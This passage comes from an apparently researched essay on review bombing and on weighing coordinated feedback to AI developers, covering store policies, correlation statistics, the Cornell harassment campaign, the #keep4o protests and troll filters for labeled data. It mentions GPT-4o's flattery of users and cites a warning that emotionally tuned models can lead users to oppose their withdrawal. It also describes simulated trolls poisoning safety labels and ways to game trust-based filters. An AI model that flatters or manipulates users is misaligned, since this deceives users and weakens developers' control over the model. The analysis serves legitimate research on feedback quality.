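About 79 per cent of these came from accounts that had still reviewed nothing else six months later. The same was true of the game's defenders, though the pattern looks like a sign of fake accounts. A wave of very negative reviews in the first four to six days gave way to a wave of very positive ones, and about 70 per cent of all scores were 0, 1 or 10. Reviewers at both extremes had less experience of the site and used a narrower range of words than those who gave middling scores. The vocabulary measure tracked review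 length almost exactly, so the narrower range mostly means that people with extreme views wrote less.

Some reviewers who gave the game 10 wrote that they didn't think it deserved a 10 but wanted to cancel out the zeros. They were manipulating the score, because their ratings misrepresented their judgement, though unlike most manipulators they admitted it openly.

Cantone and colleagues then sorted the reviews by the words they contained. One review could fall into several categories.

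| Words in the review about | Reviews | Average score | Gave 10 | Gave 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 7,126 | 3.05 | 15% | 55% |
| LGBTQ people, including slurs | 5,039 | 4.20 | 24% | 43% |
| Other people's opinions or honesty | 20,060 | 5.93 | 39% | 27% |
| Graphics, story, characters and so on | 36,547 | 5.06 | 30% | 34% |

About 39 per cent of the reviews commented on other people's opinions, nearly three times the share that used political language. Many people had apparently come to argue about the rating itself. Later negative reviews were more likely to mention only technical matters. The researchers suggest that some review bombers may have switched to technical arguments because the political ones were backfiring, but it may also be that more of the later critics had played the game.

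The researchers looked for fake reviews by checking for usernames made only of numbers, near-identical names or texts, and words or letters repeated to reach the minimum length. They found 1,722 suspicious reviews, less than 4 per cent of the total. This is probably an undercount, because careful fakes would pass these checks and Metacritic may already have deleted others. Still, they found no evidence that a few people with many accounts wrote most of the reviews.

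*A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings* (2024) covers more games but uses a weaker method to identify review bombing. The researchers started with 513,250 ratings and selected games that critics had rated far above users, which left 52,863 reviews of 68 games. Such a gap can also mean that the critics missed something, so this method can be used to describe angry reviews but doesn't distinguish a campaign from honest disagreement.

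### Valve's graphs and its relevance test

Valve first tried to explain review bombs to shoppers without removing them from the score. In September 2017, players posted a wave of negative reviews of the game Firewatch after its developer used a copyright claim against the YouTuber PewDiePie, who had used a racial slur in a livestream. Valve considered locking reviews during such waves but didn't want to stop players from discussing what had upset them, according to the MetaFilter post *it's easy to spot temporary distortions in the reviews*.

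Valve left the reviewing rules alone and added graphs of positive and negative reviews over time, as Wawro (2017) reported in *Steam considers preventing review bombs, adds graphs instead*. Firewatch's page also carried a notice giving the dates of the burst of reviews. Tom's Hardware's *Valve Responds To Steam 'Review Bombs' With New Histograms* quotes Valve's view that the bombers "are fulfilling the goal of User Reviews" because they are telling others why not to buy the game. But Valve also thought the bombers made the score a worse guide to whether a buyer would be happy.

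In March 2019 it went further. TechRaptor's *Valve Updates Steam Review Policy to Defuse Review Bombing* (2019) describes the start of the new process, which works like this:

1. Software watches every game on Steam for unusual review activity, without trying to work out the cause.
2. It alerts a team at Valve, who look through reviews and community discussions to find out what happened.
3. If the team decides that the burst is off-topic, it marks the dates, and Steam leaves every review from that period out of the score.
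4. The reviews stay on the page with a notice, and users can change a setting to include them in the scores they see.

Valve classes a burst of reviews as off-topic if it considers the subject "unrelated to the likelihood that future purchasers will be happy". It was still applying this rule in September 2026, in the Hearts of Iron IV dispute.

The test is easier to apply than one based on sincerity, because Valve's staff can read what reviewers are complaining about but can't observe whether they are sincere. It would exclude most complaints about the Firewatch developer's copyright claim against PewDiePie, however many people complained, without requiring Valve to decide who was right.

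### Complaints that the test handles badly

Valve counts complaints about copy protection and licence agreements as off-topic. According to PC Gamer's *Valve takes steps against Steam review bombs*, Valve's reasoning is that most users don't care much about these issues, and those who do are often willing to read further before they buy.

This is reasonable if the copy protection goes unnoticed, but players often notice it. In 2008, buyers of Spore could install the game only three times. In January 2024, Capcom added copy protection to an old game, Resident Evil Revelations, that slowed it down and blocked players' modifications. Capcom removed the software after a review bombing but said it would restore it after fixing the performance problems. A shopper would want to know about either case. The Helldivers 2 account requirement also resembles a licence change, but it affected whether people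 in some countries could buy the game.

Complaints about how a studio treats its workers are harder to classify. Overwatch 2 became Steam's worst-rated game within 48 hours of its release there in August 2023. Reviewers complained about cancelled features and expensive extras, but also about the sexual harassment of women who worked for its publisher. The harassment didn't change how the game played, but some purchasers would be unhappy to learn that they had given the company money, so this complaint can also pass Valve's test if enough purchasers care.

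Valve's test is how likely people are to enjoy a product, so it can exclude a minority's moral objection even when the objection is sound. If 3 per cent of purchasers share an objection, the other 97 per cent may still be happy with what they bought, and a game made by mistreated workers could satisfy every purchaser.

Relevance also depends on where the complaint appears. In February 2025, the developers of Hearts of Iron IV announced a fictional history in which India could form an empire with claims on parts of modern China. According to Gamepressure's *Paradox games under fire*, angry Chinese players review-bombed almost every Paradox game, including the space game Stellaris. Fair or not, the objection was relevant to Hearts of Iron IV because it concerned that game's planned contents, but on the Stellaris page it concerned only the company.

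The reviewers of Tabletop Simulator had a better case. In January 2022, players found that the game's chat filter, meant to stop homophobic and transphobic insults, also blocked positive statements about being gay. They review-bombed the game, and the developers shut down the public chat while they reconsidered the filter. Most players would never have triggered the fault, just as most users of Microsoft's chatbot Zo would never have mentioned a bar mitzvah. Valve's staff could easily have judged the complaint political and therefore off-topic, although it described a defect in the product.

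A complaint about a wrong that has no name yet is even harder to classify, because reviewers may describe it in many different ways. Staff would have to notice what the reviews had in common before they could ask whether it was relevant, and might find it easier to conclude that the reviewers were just angry with the company.

An AI developer could make the same mistake by counting only complaints about whether an answer helped the person who asked, because an answer that demeans a small community may still help everyone who requests it.

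### Excluding a whole period

Valve leaves every review from the marked dates out of the overall score, including ordinary ones. It told PC Gamer that it can investigate the cause of a burst but can't feasibly read every review. It also argued that bursts are usually short, so leaving out those dates has a negligible effect on the score.

Suppose a game has 10,000 reviews, of which 90 per cent are positive. In one week it receives 1,700 negative reviews about a developer's politics, 200 negative reviews saying that a new update has made the game unplayable for colour-blind people, and 100 positive reviews. With every review included, the score falls to 75.8 per cent. If Valve could remove only the reviews about politics, it would be 88.3 per cent. Excluding the whole week's reviews leaves it at 90 per cent.

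Valve is right that the difference between 88.3 and 90 is small. But the only reviews about colour-blind players no longer count toward the score, and a reader would have to find them among 1,700 others about politics. Excluding such reviews would matter more for a new game, which has fewer earlier reviews. Someone who wanted to hide a legitimate complaint could also start an off-topic campaign in the same week and hope that Valve excluded both.

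Some reviews mix relevant and irrelevant complaints. Championat's *Турки уничтожают рейтинг Hearts of iron 4 из-за скандала с бывшим президентом* quotes a reviewer who was furious about the remarks on Atatürk but also complained about steep prices and the lack of a Turkish translation, both of which would matter to a buyer in Turkey. Reading each review wouldn't settle how to count this one, since the reviewer gave a single verdict for all these reasons.

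Steam can now also limit a burst's effect by scoring reviews separately by language. In January 2026, a store page showed these scores for languages with enough reviews, alongside the filter for off-topic activity. If only Turkish-speaking reviewers are angry, the Turkish score can fall without lowering the English one. Separate scores keep a group's complaint visible to people who share its language but make it easier for everyone else to miss. They don't help a minority that speaks the same language as the majority.

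### Proof of purchase

After the Captain Marvel dispute, Rotten Tomatoes stopped showing the percentage of people who wanted to see a film and closed comments until the film's release. In May 2019, it introduced a default audience score that counted only ratings from people whose ticket purchases it could confirm, at first through the ticket seller Fandango. Visitors could still choose to see everyone's ratings.

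Ratings of Grand Theft Auto VI, which came out on 19 November 2026, show how much a score can depend on who is allowed to rate. PlayCentral's *GTA 6* (2026) compared two scores two days after release. On Metacritic, where anyone can rate a game, the PlayStation 5 version had 5.4 out of 10 from about 33,000 ratings. On the German PlayStation Store, where reviewers must own the game, it had 4.84 out of 5 from more than 184,000 ratings. Only 3 per cent of those owners gave it one star.

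Some of Metacritic's open ratings of *Grand Theft Auto 6* came from people who had never played it. Fortress of Solitude's *GTA 6 Is Being Review-Bombed on Metacritic* quotes one who admitted this, along with others who objected to "woke" content. Some fans of the game retaliated by giving low scores to old games such as *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, and fans of those games responded with perfect scores (Contreras, 2026, *Grand Theft Auto 6 Controversy Sparks Retaliatory Review Bombing on Metacritic*), so these ratings gave readers no information about the old games.

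The owners weren't a neutral sample either, because they had chosen to spend $80 on the game, often before it came out. Many had probably not finished it when they rated it. Requiring proof of purchase excludes people who know nothing about a product, but it also excludes people who had a good reason not to buy it. For example, members of a small community may be the least likely to buy a ticket to a film that demeans them.

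A chatbot company knows that an account rating an answer has received it. This is a kind of proof of use, but it doesn't show that the user read the answer, is being honest or has only one account. Such ratings also leave out people whom the answers describe but who don't use the chatbot.

### Waiting periods, alerts and juries

Metacritic makes users wait 36 hours after a game's release before they can rate it. PlayCentral points out that this prevents premature reviews but doesn't stop an organised campaign, which can start when the wait ends. The wait gives honest people time to form a view, though 36 hours is not much time for a long game.

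Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, can pause new reviews when a business is in the news. It puts an alert on the page, and its staff remove reviews that don't describe a customer's own experience. In 2020 it added a special alert for businesses accused of racist behaviour, with a link to a news report. Customers can learn of the accusation without it changing the star rating, and people who have never visited the business don't need to pretend they have. But the alert requires a kind of wrong that Yelp already recognises and a journalist who has covered it, so it wouldn't help a few people with an unfamiliar complaint.

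In late 2023, Goodreads gave itself a similar power to pause ratings. Such a pause would have stopped the one-star ratings of The Snow Forest, which were the clearest sign on the site that Ukrainian readers objected to the book.

Cantone and colleagues argue against relying on removal, because readers may see it as proof that the site has taken sides. They propose letting people rate a product both before and after its release, and keeping both ratings. Readers could then compare expectations with experience, and a burst of new accounts before the release would look more suspicious than one on release day.

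They also propose a kind of jury, in which experienced users would judge reviews assigned by the site, and their judgements would affect how much each review counted. Because jurors couldn't choose which reviews to judge, a group would find it harder to promote its own side through the system. The researchers haven't tested either idea, and a jury's value would depend on who qualified for it. In their data, only 21 per cent of reviewers had reviewed anything else. If members of a small community rarely post reviews, few of them would become jurors, and an objection to a demeaning product would mostly be judged by people who hadn't noticed the problem.

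## Coordination: what it does and does not show about sincerity

When hundreds of complaints arrive in the same hour and repeat the same sentences, the senders have probably been in touch with each other. Whether they mean what they wrote is a separate question, and it also arises for people who acted alone.

| | Sincere | Insincere |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated | An association of deaf users agrees to mark down every answer that calls sign language "miming" | A company tells its staff to report answers that mention its product recall as false |
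| Not coordinated | In April 2025, GPT-4o users each give a thumbs-up to a flattering answer because they like it | Users who lose an argument because of a chatbot's correct answer each mark it as wrong out of annoyance |

Coordination can still be some evidence of insincerity. Suppose 80 per cent of insincere campaigns use a shared script and 40 per cent of sincere ones do. A developer who thought a campaign equally likely to be sincere or insincere should, on finding a script, lower the chance that it is sincere from 50 to about 33 per cent. If 90 per cent of campaigns on the subject are sincere, the chance falls only from 90 to about 82 per cent. Organisers of sincere campaigns have good reasons to write a script, since it saves their supporters time and makes the complaints easy to count. Petition signatories also endorse a shared text, and few people would take this as a sign that they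 are lying.

### Why copied voices add little

A better argument for discounting coordinated voices applies even if every one of them is sincere. The jury theorem, published by the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785, is about a group that votes on a question with a right answer. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters judge independently, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. But if ten of the 11 copy the eleventh, the group is right only 60 per cent of the time, the same as one person.

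Voters are independent when one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. They can still agree, because they may all have noticed the same fact.

A standard formula in statistics measures how much is lost when mistakes are connected. Treat each voice as an estimate with some random error, and let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. If one estimate has variance σ², the average of n estimates has variance σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The average of m independent estimates has variance σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent voices that would be worth as much:

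m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Correlation r | 200 voices count as | 10,000 voices count as | Upper limit for any number of voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 10,000 | None |
| 0.01 | 67 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If one person runs 200 accounts, the correlation between the accounts is 1, so the formula counts them as one person. Even a slight correlation puts a low limit on how much a campaign can count. With r at 0.05, thirty people who complained independently would outweigh a campaign of any size.

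But people's answers can depend on each other even when nobody has organised them. *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities* (Latane and Wolf, 1981) describes an experiment in which 1,008 people at Ohio State University signed "yes" or "no" on questions about local newspapers. The researchers had already put up to 12 signatures on some of the sheets. A single earlier signature led about 20 per cent of those who would otherwise have disagreed to sign on the same side, and further signatures each added less.

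Ordinary chatbot users don't usually see each other's ratings, which removes this kind of influence, but they can still make the same mistake for the same reason, as the people who liked GPT-4o's flattery did. If errors in thumbs-ups have a correlation of only 0.01, ten million thumbs-ups give no more information than 100 independent judgements. A developer who applies the discount only to organised groups will therefore give other users' ratings too much weight.

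The jury theorem also works in reverse. If each voter has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 101 independent voters is right about 2 per cent of the time. When most people haven't learned to notice a wrong, the majority of a large group may be almost certain to miss it, even if the voters are perfectly independent.

### Whether followers add any evidence

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who got a belief from another person adds any evidence for it. In a 2001 paper on how a novice should choose between experts who disagree, Alvin Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A follower would agree with the guru whether the claim was true or false, so the follower's agreement gives the novice no new evidence about the claim.

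David Coady replied in *When experts disagree* (2006) that Goldman's general principle is false and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that there is no satisfactory definition of the kind of dependence that would make agreement worthless. Someone who relies on another person can still check whether that person is trustworthy and watch for signs that the claim is wrong. A doctor who adopts a colleague's diagnosis after reading the notes has relied on the colleague, but she could have objected.

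In *Belief dependence* (2019), Zach Barnett argues that the weight of a group's agreement depends on how predictable it was. If anyone could have known for certain beforehand that twenty people would agree, their shared belief counts only as much as one person's. It can count for more if some of them might have disagreed.

Suppose an organiser asks people to join a complaint, and each of them joins 90 per cent of the time if the complaint is sound and 60 per cent of the time if it isn't. Each person who joins multiplies the odds that it is sound by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. If ten people decide separately and all join, they multiply the odds by about 58, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 98 per cent. If the ten are followers who would have joined whether or not it was sound, the odds don't change.

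Refusals to join matter even more. In this example, each refusal multiplies the odds by 0.1 / 0.4, or a quarter, so ten refusals would far outweigh ten people joining. The developer sees only those who joined, so to count the refusals it would need to know how many people the organiser asked.

### How women at Cornell named sexual harassment

People often develop moral insights by talking to each other, but the discount assumes that they have something to contribute before they talk and that talking only spreads it. The philosopher Miranda Fricker made one case of such insight famous in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), using Susan Brownmiller's memoir *In Our Time*. Baker (2005) tells the story in more detail in *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement*, using interviews and documents as well as the memoir.

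Carmita Wood, a 44-year-old mother of four, was an administrative assistant to a Cornell University professor. She resigned after the stress of fending off his sexual advances made her physically ill. New York State refused her unemployment benefits, calling her reasons "personal" and "non-compelling".

Wood asked for help from the women's section of Cornell's Human Affairs Program, which Lin Farley ran with two friends, Susan Meyer and Karen Sauvigné. In autumn 1974, Farley had taught a course on women and work. Because little had been written on the subject, she asked her students to talk about their own jobs. Each of them turned out to have left or lost at least one job because of men's behaviour. When Wood then told her story, the women realised that they had all experienced something similar. Sauvigné recalled that "none of us had ever told anyone before".

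Blakemore writes on the History channel's website that the group considered "coercion" and "intimidation" before choosing "sexual harassment". Farley thought they needed a name so that everyone would be talking about the same thing. The phrase appeared in a press release on 3 April 1975. Baker credits the group with coining it, but WFAE's *The Woman Who Popularized The Term 'Sexual Harassment'* (2017) describes it as already in academic or feminist use before Farley testified about it in New York City that April. Others may therefore have used it first.

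The women organised openly. *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation*, a press release by Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné (1975), announced a campaign and a date on which women would speak about what had happened to them. Sauvigné also wrote to female lawyers, using mailing lists from a civil liberties group. The event on 4 May drew 275 women, and about twenty testified. A filter that removed any complaint showing signs of a shared plan, a shared phrase and a sudden start would have removed theirs.

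The women's experiences were much more independent than the wording of their complaints. They had been harassed by different men in different jobs, many of them before they had met each other. A developer who estimated r from their phrases would get a value close to 1, but the estimate would be far lower if the developer knew what had happened to each woman.

Other women had recognised the wrong without the Cornell group's help. Baker describes lawsuits that individual women had filed around the country since the early 1970s. Three of the six plaintiffs in the leading early cases were Black, and two of these initially complained of both race and sex discrimination. Baker argues that their familiarity with racial discrimination helped them see sexual coercion at work as discrimination too. So they could understand much of what had happened to them by comparing it with a wrong that already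 had a name, which complicates the idea that nobody could make sense of it before 1975.

Five of the six district courts that first heard these separate complaints ruled against the women, and judges dismissed the problem as personal and isolated. Appeal courts began to reverse the decisions in 1977. Baker thinks the activists' publicity contributed to the change, so it probably took both separate complaints and an organised campaign to get the wrong recognised.

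### Knowledge that people work out together

Standpoint theory gives a general reason to expect cases like this. Nancy Hartsock, Sandra Harding and other feminist philosophers developed it in the 1970s and 1980s. It holds that people in a subordinate position can come to know things about society that those who benefit from their subordination tend to miss. In most versions, people achieve a standpoint by comparing their experiences and working out what explains them, rather than getting one automatically from their position.

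Before Farley's class, each woman knew what had happened to her but could blame it on one unpleasant boss. She couldn't see from her own case that the same thing was happening to women in many other jobs. By talking, the women learned something that none of them had known before. Condorcet's voters don't need to talk for this purpose, because each can already form a judgement that is more likely to be right than wrong.

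The same kind of conversation can also produce a shared error. Latane and Wolf note that influence within a faction can make its members' opinions more extreme. Users who compare grievances about a chatbot might discover a real pattern of insults or teach each other to find insults in harmless answers, and in either case they would feel that they had learned something.

People who have reflected together can also disagree about what they learned. Farley argued that sexual harassment came from men's need to control women's labour. Freada Klein, a founder of another early group, the Alliance Against Sexual Coercion, criticised her for leaving out class and race. They agreed that the conduct was common and wrong but disagreed about its cause. Standpoint theory gives a developer a reason to take an organised group's complaint seriously, but the developer still has to check whether it is correct.

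### Discounting the count but not the content

A developer can accept both the statistical argument and the Cornell case by discounting only the number of senders. If 200 people send the same explanation of an unfamiliar harm, they may count as only two people or eighteen, but the explanation is as good as if one person had sent it, and someone at the company should read it in full once.

This works only if the feedback has some content. A developer who reduces two hundred thumbs-downs without comments to two has no explanations to read. A written explanation would also have little effect if it only became one training example among millions.

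The number of people who complain can also be part of what they are reporting. The judges had called harassment an isolated problem, and Farley and colleagues wrote that the purpose of speaking out was to show how widespread it was. A developer who treated 275 women as only a few because they had organised would have helped reinforce the judges' mistake.

Whether to discount coordinated feedback therefore depends on what the developer wants to know. When 200 people repeat one argument that some conduct is wrong, the repetition adds little to the argument. But if the developer wants to know how many people have been subjected to that conduct, each truthful account adds one to the count, however closely the people have worked together. Their interests shouldn't be discounted either, because an answer can hurt every one of them whether or not they coordinated.

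A campaign still can't show how common an experience is in the whole population, because people who have had it are more likely to join. Blakemore reports that Meyer and Sauvigné commissioned a survey in which more than 75 per cent of respondents had been harassed. How well that figure represents working women in general depends on how the respondents were chosen.

### Consistent minorities in the laboratory

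Campaigners often repeat a complaint because they hope persistence will persuade people. In 1969, the social psychologist Serge Moscovici and two colleagues tested whether a few people who never waver can influence a majority.

Researchers asked groups of six to name the colours of 36 slides, all of which were blue. Four people in each group were ordinary participants, and two were confederates following the researchers' instructions. The confederates called every slide green in some groups, and called 24 green and 12 blue in others. *Moscovici et al. (1969)*, a summary for students, reports that 8.42 per cent of the participants' answers were "green" when the confederates were consistent, and 1.25 per cent when they weren't. That is about three slides per person in the first case and fewer than one in the second, so even a consistent minority left most answers unchanged.

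Participants then took a separate colour test alone. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, report that those who had heard the consistent pair used "green" for some blue-green discs that people usually see as closer to blue. The effect was stronger among people who hadn't gone along with the pair in public. Moscovici thought that a persistent minority makes people look again at the object, while a majority makes them wonder why they disagree with everyone else. But he and Personnaz conceded that participants might only have adopted the word "green".

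Their new experiment measured the colour participants saw on a white screen after each slide, a response they were unlikely to know how to fake. The results seemed to show a change in perception, but later researchers failed to replicate them and suggested that participants had just paid closer attention. Prislin (2022), in *Minority Influence*, concludes from decades of research that minorities can persuade majorities only under "a highly constrained set of circumstances". The minority in the 1969 study was also a third of the group, a much larger share than 30 users in 1,000.

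The confederates in Moscovici's experiment were coordinated and insincere when they called blue slides green, yet they were more persuasive when they did so consistently. Moscovici argues that people take consistency as a sign of conviction. Staff who judge a campaign's sincerity by its persistence could make the same mistake, since anyone can use software to repeat a complaint indefinitely with almost no effort. An honest minority may need persistence just as much, so penalising accounts that repeat the same complaint would weaken that minority too.

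Adding people to the minority also mattered less as it grew. Latane and Wolf describe a similar experiment from 1977 in which one to four confederates joined six ordinary participants and called blue slides "blue-green". Three confederates had more influence than one or two, but a fourth made no clear difference.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). GPT-4o returned for paying subscribers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did so despite further protests.

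In the largest study of the campaign, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, the independent researcher Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts published on X between August 2025 and March 2026. The posts were in 38 languages and came from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten per account. Posting rose sharply after each removal or announcement. About 11 per cent of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about collective action, such as circulating petitions, so at least part of the protest was openly organised.

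About 40 per cent of the classifiable posts gave a reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes. Of these, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31 per cent its style or the quality of its answers, 29 per cent users' rights, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could give two reasons. A language model classified the posts, and Wu has so far checked its reliability only for reasons, finding moderate to good agreement on a sample of 200 posts.

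Wu draws no conclusions about anyone's motives and doesn't establish how many people were behind the accounts. Still, most of the protesters were probably sincere. They had little obvious reason to invent an attachment to a discontinued product, and many described specific losses. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) reports that users had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around it. OpenAI attributed the model's first return to "clear feedback from a subset of Plus and Pro users", who are paying customers. Some protesters objected to being called fake accounts or spam.

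A product can influence the users who sincerely defend it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. The paper treats the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement that the replacement was less capable. GPT-4o's record of flattery makes the warning plausible. If the same model influenced thousands of people in the same way, their judgements of its quality are correlated even if they have never spoken to each other. But such influence doesn't make their distress less real, and pointing to it is a weak answer to someone who complains that two weeks' notice was too short to rebuild their work.

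OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o partly by its low use. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on any given day. If ChatGPT had 500 million users, the weekly figure OpenAI gave in April 2025, that would be half a million people. The percentage also understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers.

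If the 6,270 accounts belonged to different people whose errors had a correlation of 0.05, they would count, by the formula, as about 20 independent judges of whether GPT-4o was the better model. The correlation would not reduce the number of people who might lose something they valued.

OpenAI also considered the number of protesters separately from what they said. It was not persuaded to keep a model that so few people used, but it had heard that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. By January, it considered GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 good enough for them to switch. Many still disagreed, and in February Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were in revolt, partly because they found the newer model cold.

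## Sorting users: methods that separate trolls, spammers and dissenters

OpenAI could read what the #keep4o protesters wrote, but most feedback is a click without an explanation. A developer who doubts a click can still look at what else the same user has submitted. Someone who has marked a dozen obvious insults as harmless will probably rate the next answer unreliably too. Several methods use these records to decide whose feedback to keep.

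### Meta's test with simulated trolls

Researchers at Meta studied the problem using conversations between the public and BlenderBot 3, an experimental chatbot. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) report in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* that paid annotators judged 31 per cent of the public's messages in one dataset to be poor, and 42 per cent of the poor ones to be rude or inappropriate.

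Their main experiments used SafetyMix, a test in which simulated users each submit about ten messages and label each one safe or unsafe. A classifier learns from these labels to recognise unsafe messages. The messages were real and already had correct labels, so the researchers could turn half of the users into trolls and measure the damage. Some messages were hard to classify because their writers had tried to fool a classifier, for example by being offensive without swearing.

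| Type of troll | What these users submit | Error with no filter | Error with the combined filter | Error with perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary messages, 80% of labels reversed | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | Hard messages, 80% of labels reversed | 29% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy | Ordinary messages, 80% labelled at random | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe | Both kinds of message, all marked safe | 21% | 10% | 6% |
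| Unsafe | Both kinds of message, all marked unsafe | 22% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight | Only hard, unsafe messages, all marked safe | 21% | 28% | 5% |

For comparison, the error was 4 per cent when every user was helpful, and guessing would give 50 per cent. The combined filter, which had the best results overall, works like this:

1. Split the labelled messages into several parts. Train a model on all but one part, and have it predict the labels in the part left out. Repeat until every message has a prediction.
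2. Compare each user's labels with the predictions. If a user disagrees too often, remove everything that user submitted.
3. For the remaining users, remove only the individual labels that disagree with the predictions.
4. Train the final classifier on what is left.

With ordinary trolls, removing only suspicious labels reduced the error from 31 to 19 per cent, removing only suspicious users reduced it to 23 per cent, and doing both reduced it to 12 per cent. Deleting everything a troll submits wastes correct labels, because these trolls labelled a fifth of their messages correctly. Of the examples the combined filter removed, 46 per cent weren't trolling. When there were no trolls, it removed some honest data and raised the error from 4 to 5 per cent.

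It raised the error with gaslight trolls from 21 to 28 per cent, and removing whole users without the second check raised it to 38 per cent. Ju and colleagues suspect this was partly because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages.

### Why a dissenter can look like a troll

The filter treats disagreement with a model's prediction as a sign of bad faith. This works when the model's predictions are already roughly right. In SafetyMix, the helpful users were always right, and no user was right about something that the model and everyone else had missed.

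A second filter from the same study shows what would happen to such a person. Let *p* be the predicted probability that a message is unsafe. A label's trustworthiness, *f*, is p if the user marked the message unsafe and 1 − p if they marked it safe. The filter then computes

score = α × f + (1 − α) × (the average f of the user's other labels),

where α sets how much the label itself counts compared with the user's record. It removes labels with low scores.

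Suppose a chatbot uses a demeaning name that few people outside a small community recognise as an insult, and the model gives each answer containing it a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe. One member marks three of these answers as unsafe and rates nothing else, so each of her complaints scores 0.1. Another member marks the same three answers as unsafe but also gives seven routine ratings that the model considers 90 per cent likely to be right. With α at 0.5, each of the second member's complaints scores 0.41. If the cut-off is 0.3, the filter deletes the first member's complaints and keeps the second's identical ones.

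Like Resnick and Sami's Influence Limiter, this filter favours people with a long record. An attacker who knows how it works can earn trust with routine ratings and then use that trust to manipulate the results.

A bigot who marks the demeaning name as safe would get an *f* of 0.9 for that label, because the model also classifies it as safe. Gaslight trolls benefit from the same weakness. The filter that checked labels one at a time found 68 per cent of the ordinary trolls' bad examples but only 12 per cent of the gaslight trolls'. So when the model can't detect a harm, people who deny it can look more reliable than people who report it.

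### Trolls who are consistently wrong

Filters that rely on the consensus also fail if trolls outnumber everyone else. In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan (2023) tried a method from automated essay marking, in which several people grade each essay and a statistical model corrects for how each person grades.

In his simulations, five users from a pool of 50 labelled each message. The method, called latent class analysis, sorts messages into two clusters using only the pattern of labels. It also estimates how often each user marks the messages in each cluster as safe. A user who nearly always gives the wrong label is therefore as informative as one who nearly always gives the right one, because the method can flip their labels.

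The method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy even when 90 per cent of users were trolls who reversed 95 per cent of their labels. Under those conditions, a majority vote of five raters would be right only about 2 per cent of the time. When the same share of users labelled at random, the method did badly, sometimes worse than a majority vote.

The clusters don't show which messages are safe, so Ilagan assumes the larger cluster is the safe one, since a decent chatbot should produce safe answers more than half the time. He writes that "trust has to be put somewhere", and accepts that this assumption moves it from the users to the chatbot.

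The method would work poorly for people with minority moral views. It describes each user by a single pair of rates, so someone who agrees with everyone about ordinary insults but also objects to an unfamiliar one looks slightly careless about everything. It also requires each user to have given both kinds of label, so it would have to leave out anyone who uses the feedback button only to report harmful answers, as many honest objectors probably do.

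### Spam filters and minority opinion

Companies that pay people to label data have a related problem, because some labelers click through the task without reading it. Many filters look for these spammers by checking whose answers are unusual. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested how this filtering affects data on questions where honest people disagree.

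They needed datasets that identified spammers and still included their answers. Of the 22 they considered, they could use only two. The first, DICES-350, contains 123 people's judgments of whether 350 items were harmful. The dataset's makers had classed 19 of these people as spammers. The second was a survey of 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, about their experiences there; 40 of them were classed as spammers. The classifications reportedly rested on several kinds of evidence, including attention checks, but some may be wrong.

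The researchers ranked the people in each dataset by three measures of reliability. MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) estimates how likely each person is to give the true answer. CrowdTruth measures how much a person agrees with the others, and penalises disagreement less when an item is ambiguous. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two people after allowing for chance. They removed the lowest-ranked people a few at a time and compared the results with those from removing people at random.

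On the survey, no method classified people more accurately than assuming that nobody was a spammer, which is correct for 167 of the 207 people. On DICES-350, MACE and Cohen's kappa were more accurate than that assumption when they removed fewer than 10 per cent of people, and were most accurate at 2 to 4 per cent. CrowdTruth soon became less accurate than the assumption as it removed more people, and it reduced the variety of opinion fastest because it often removed dissenters instead of spammers.

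Most spammers gave ratings that looked like everyone else's. The few who stood out usually gave almost the same rating every time, so their ratings were less random than those of honest people. Suppose the majority rates 80 of 100 answers harmless. A spammer who clicks "harmless" every time agrees with the majority on 80 answers, while a careful person who differs from the majority on 25 agrees on only 75. A filter that removes the people who agree least with the majority would remove the careful person before the spammer.

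When Fleisig and colleagues added artificial spammers, all three methods were good at finding those who answered at random. The methods were usually bad at finding those who always gave the most common answer, though MACE found all of them in DICES-350.

The researchers recommend removing fewer than 5 per cent of people. In DICES-350 that is six people at most, so at least 13 of the 19 spammers would stay. They also suggest using other signals, such as time spent on a task or accuracy on test questions with known answers. These can show whether a person is paying attention, but if the test questions involve moral disputes, the developer would be checking for agreement again.

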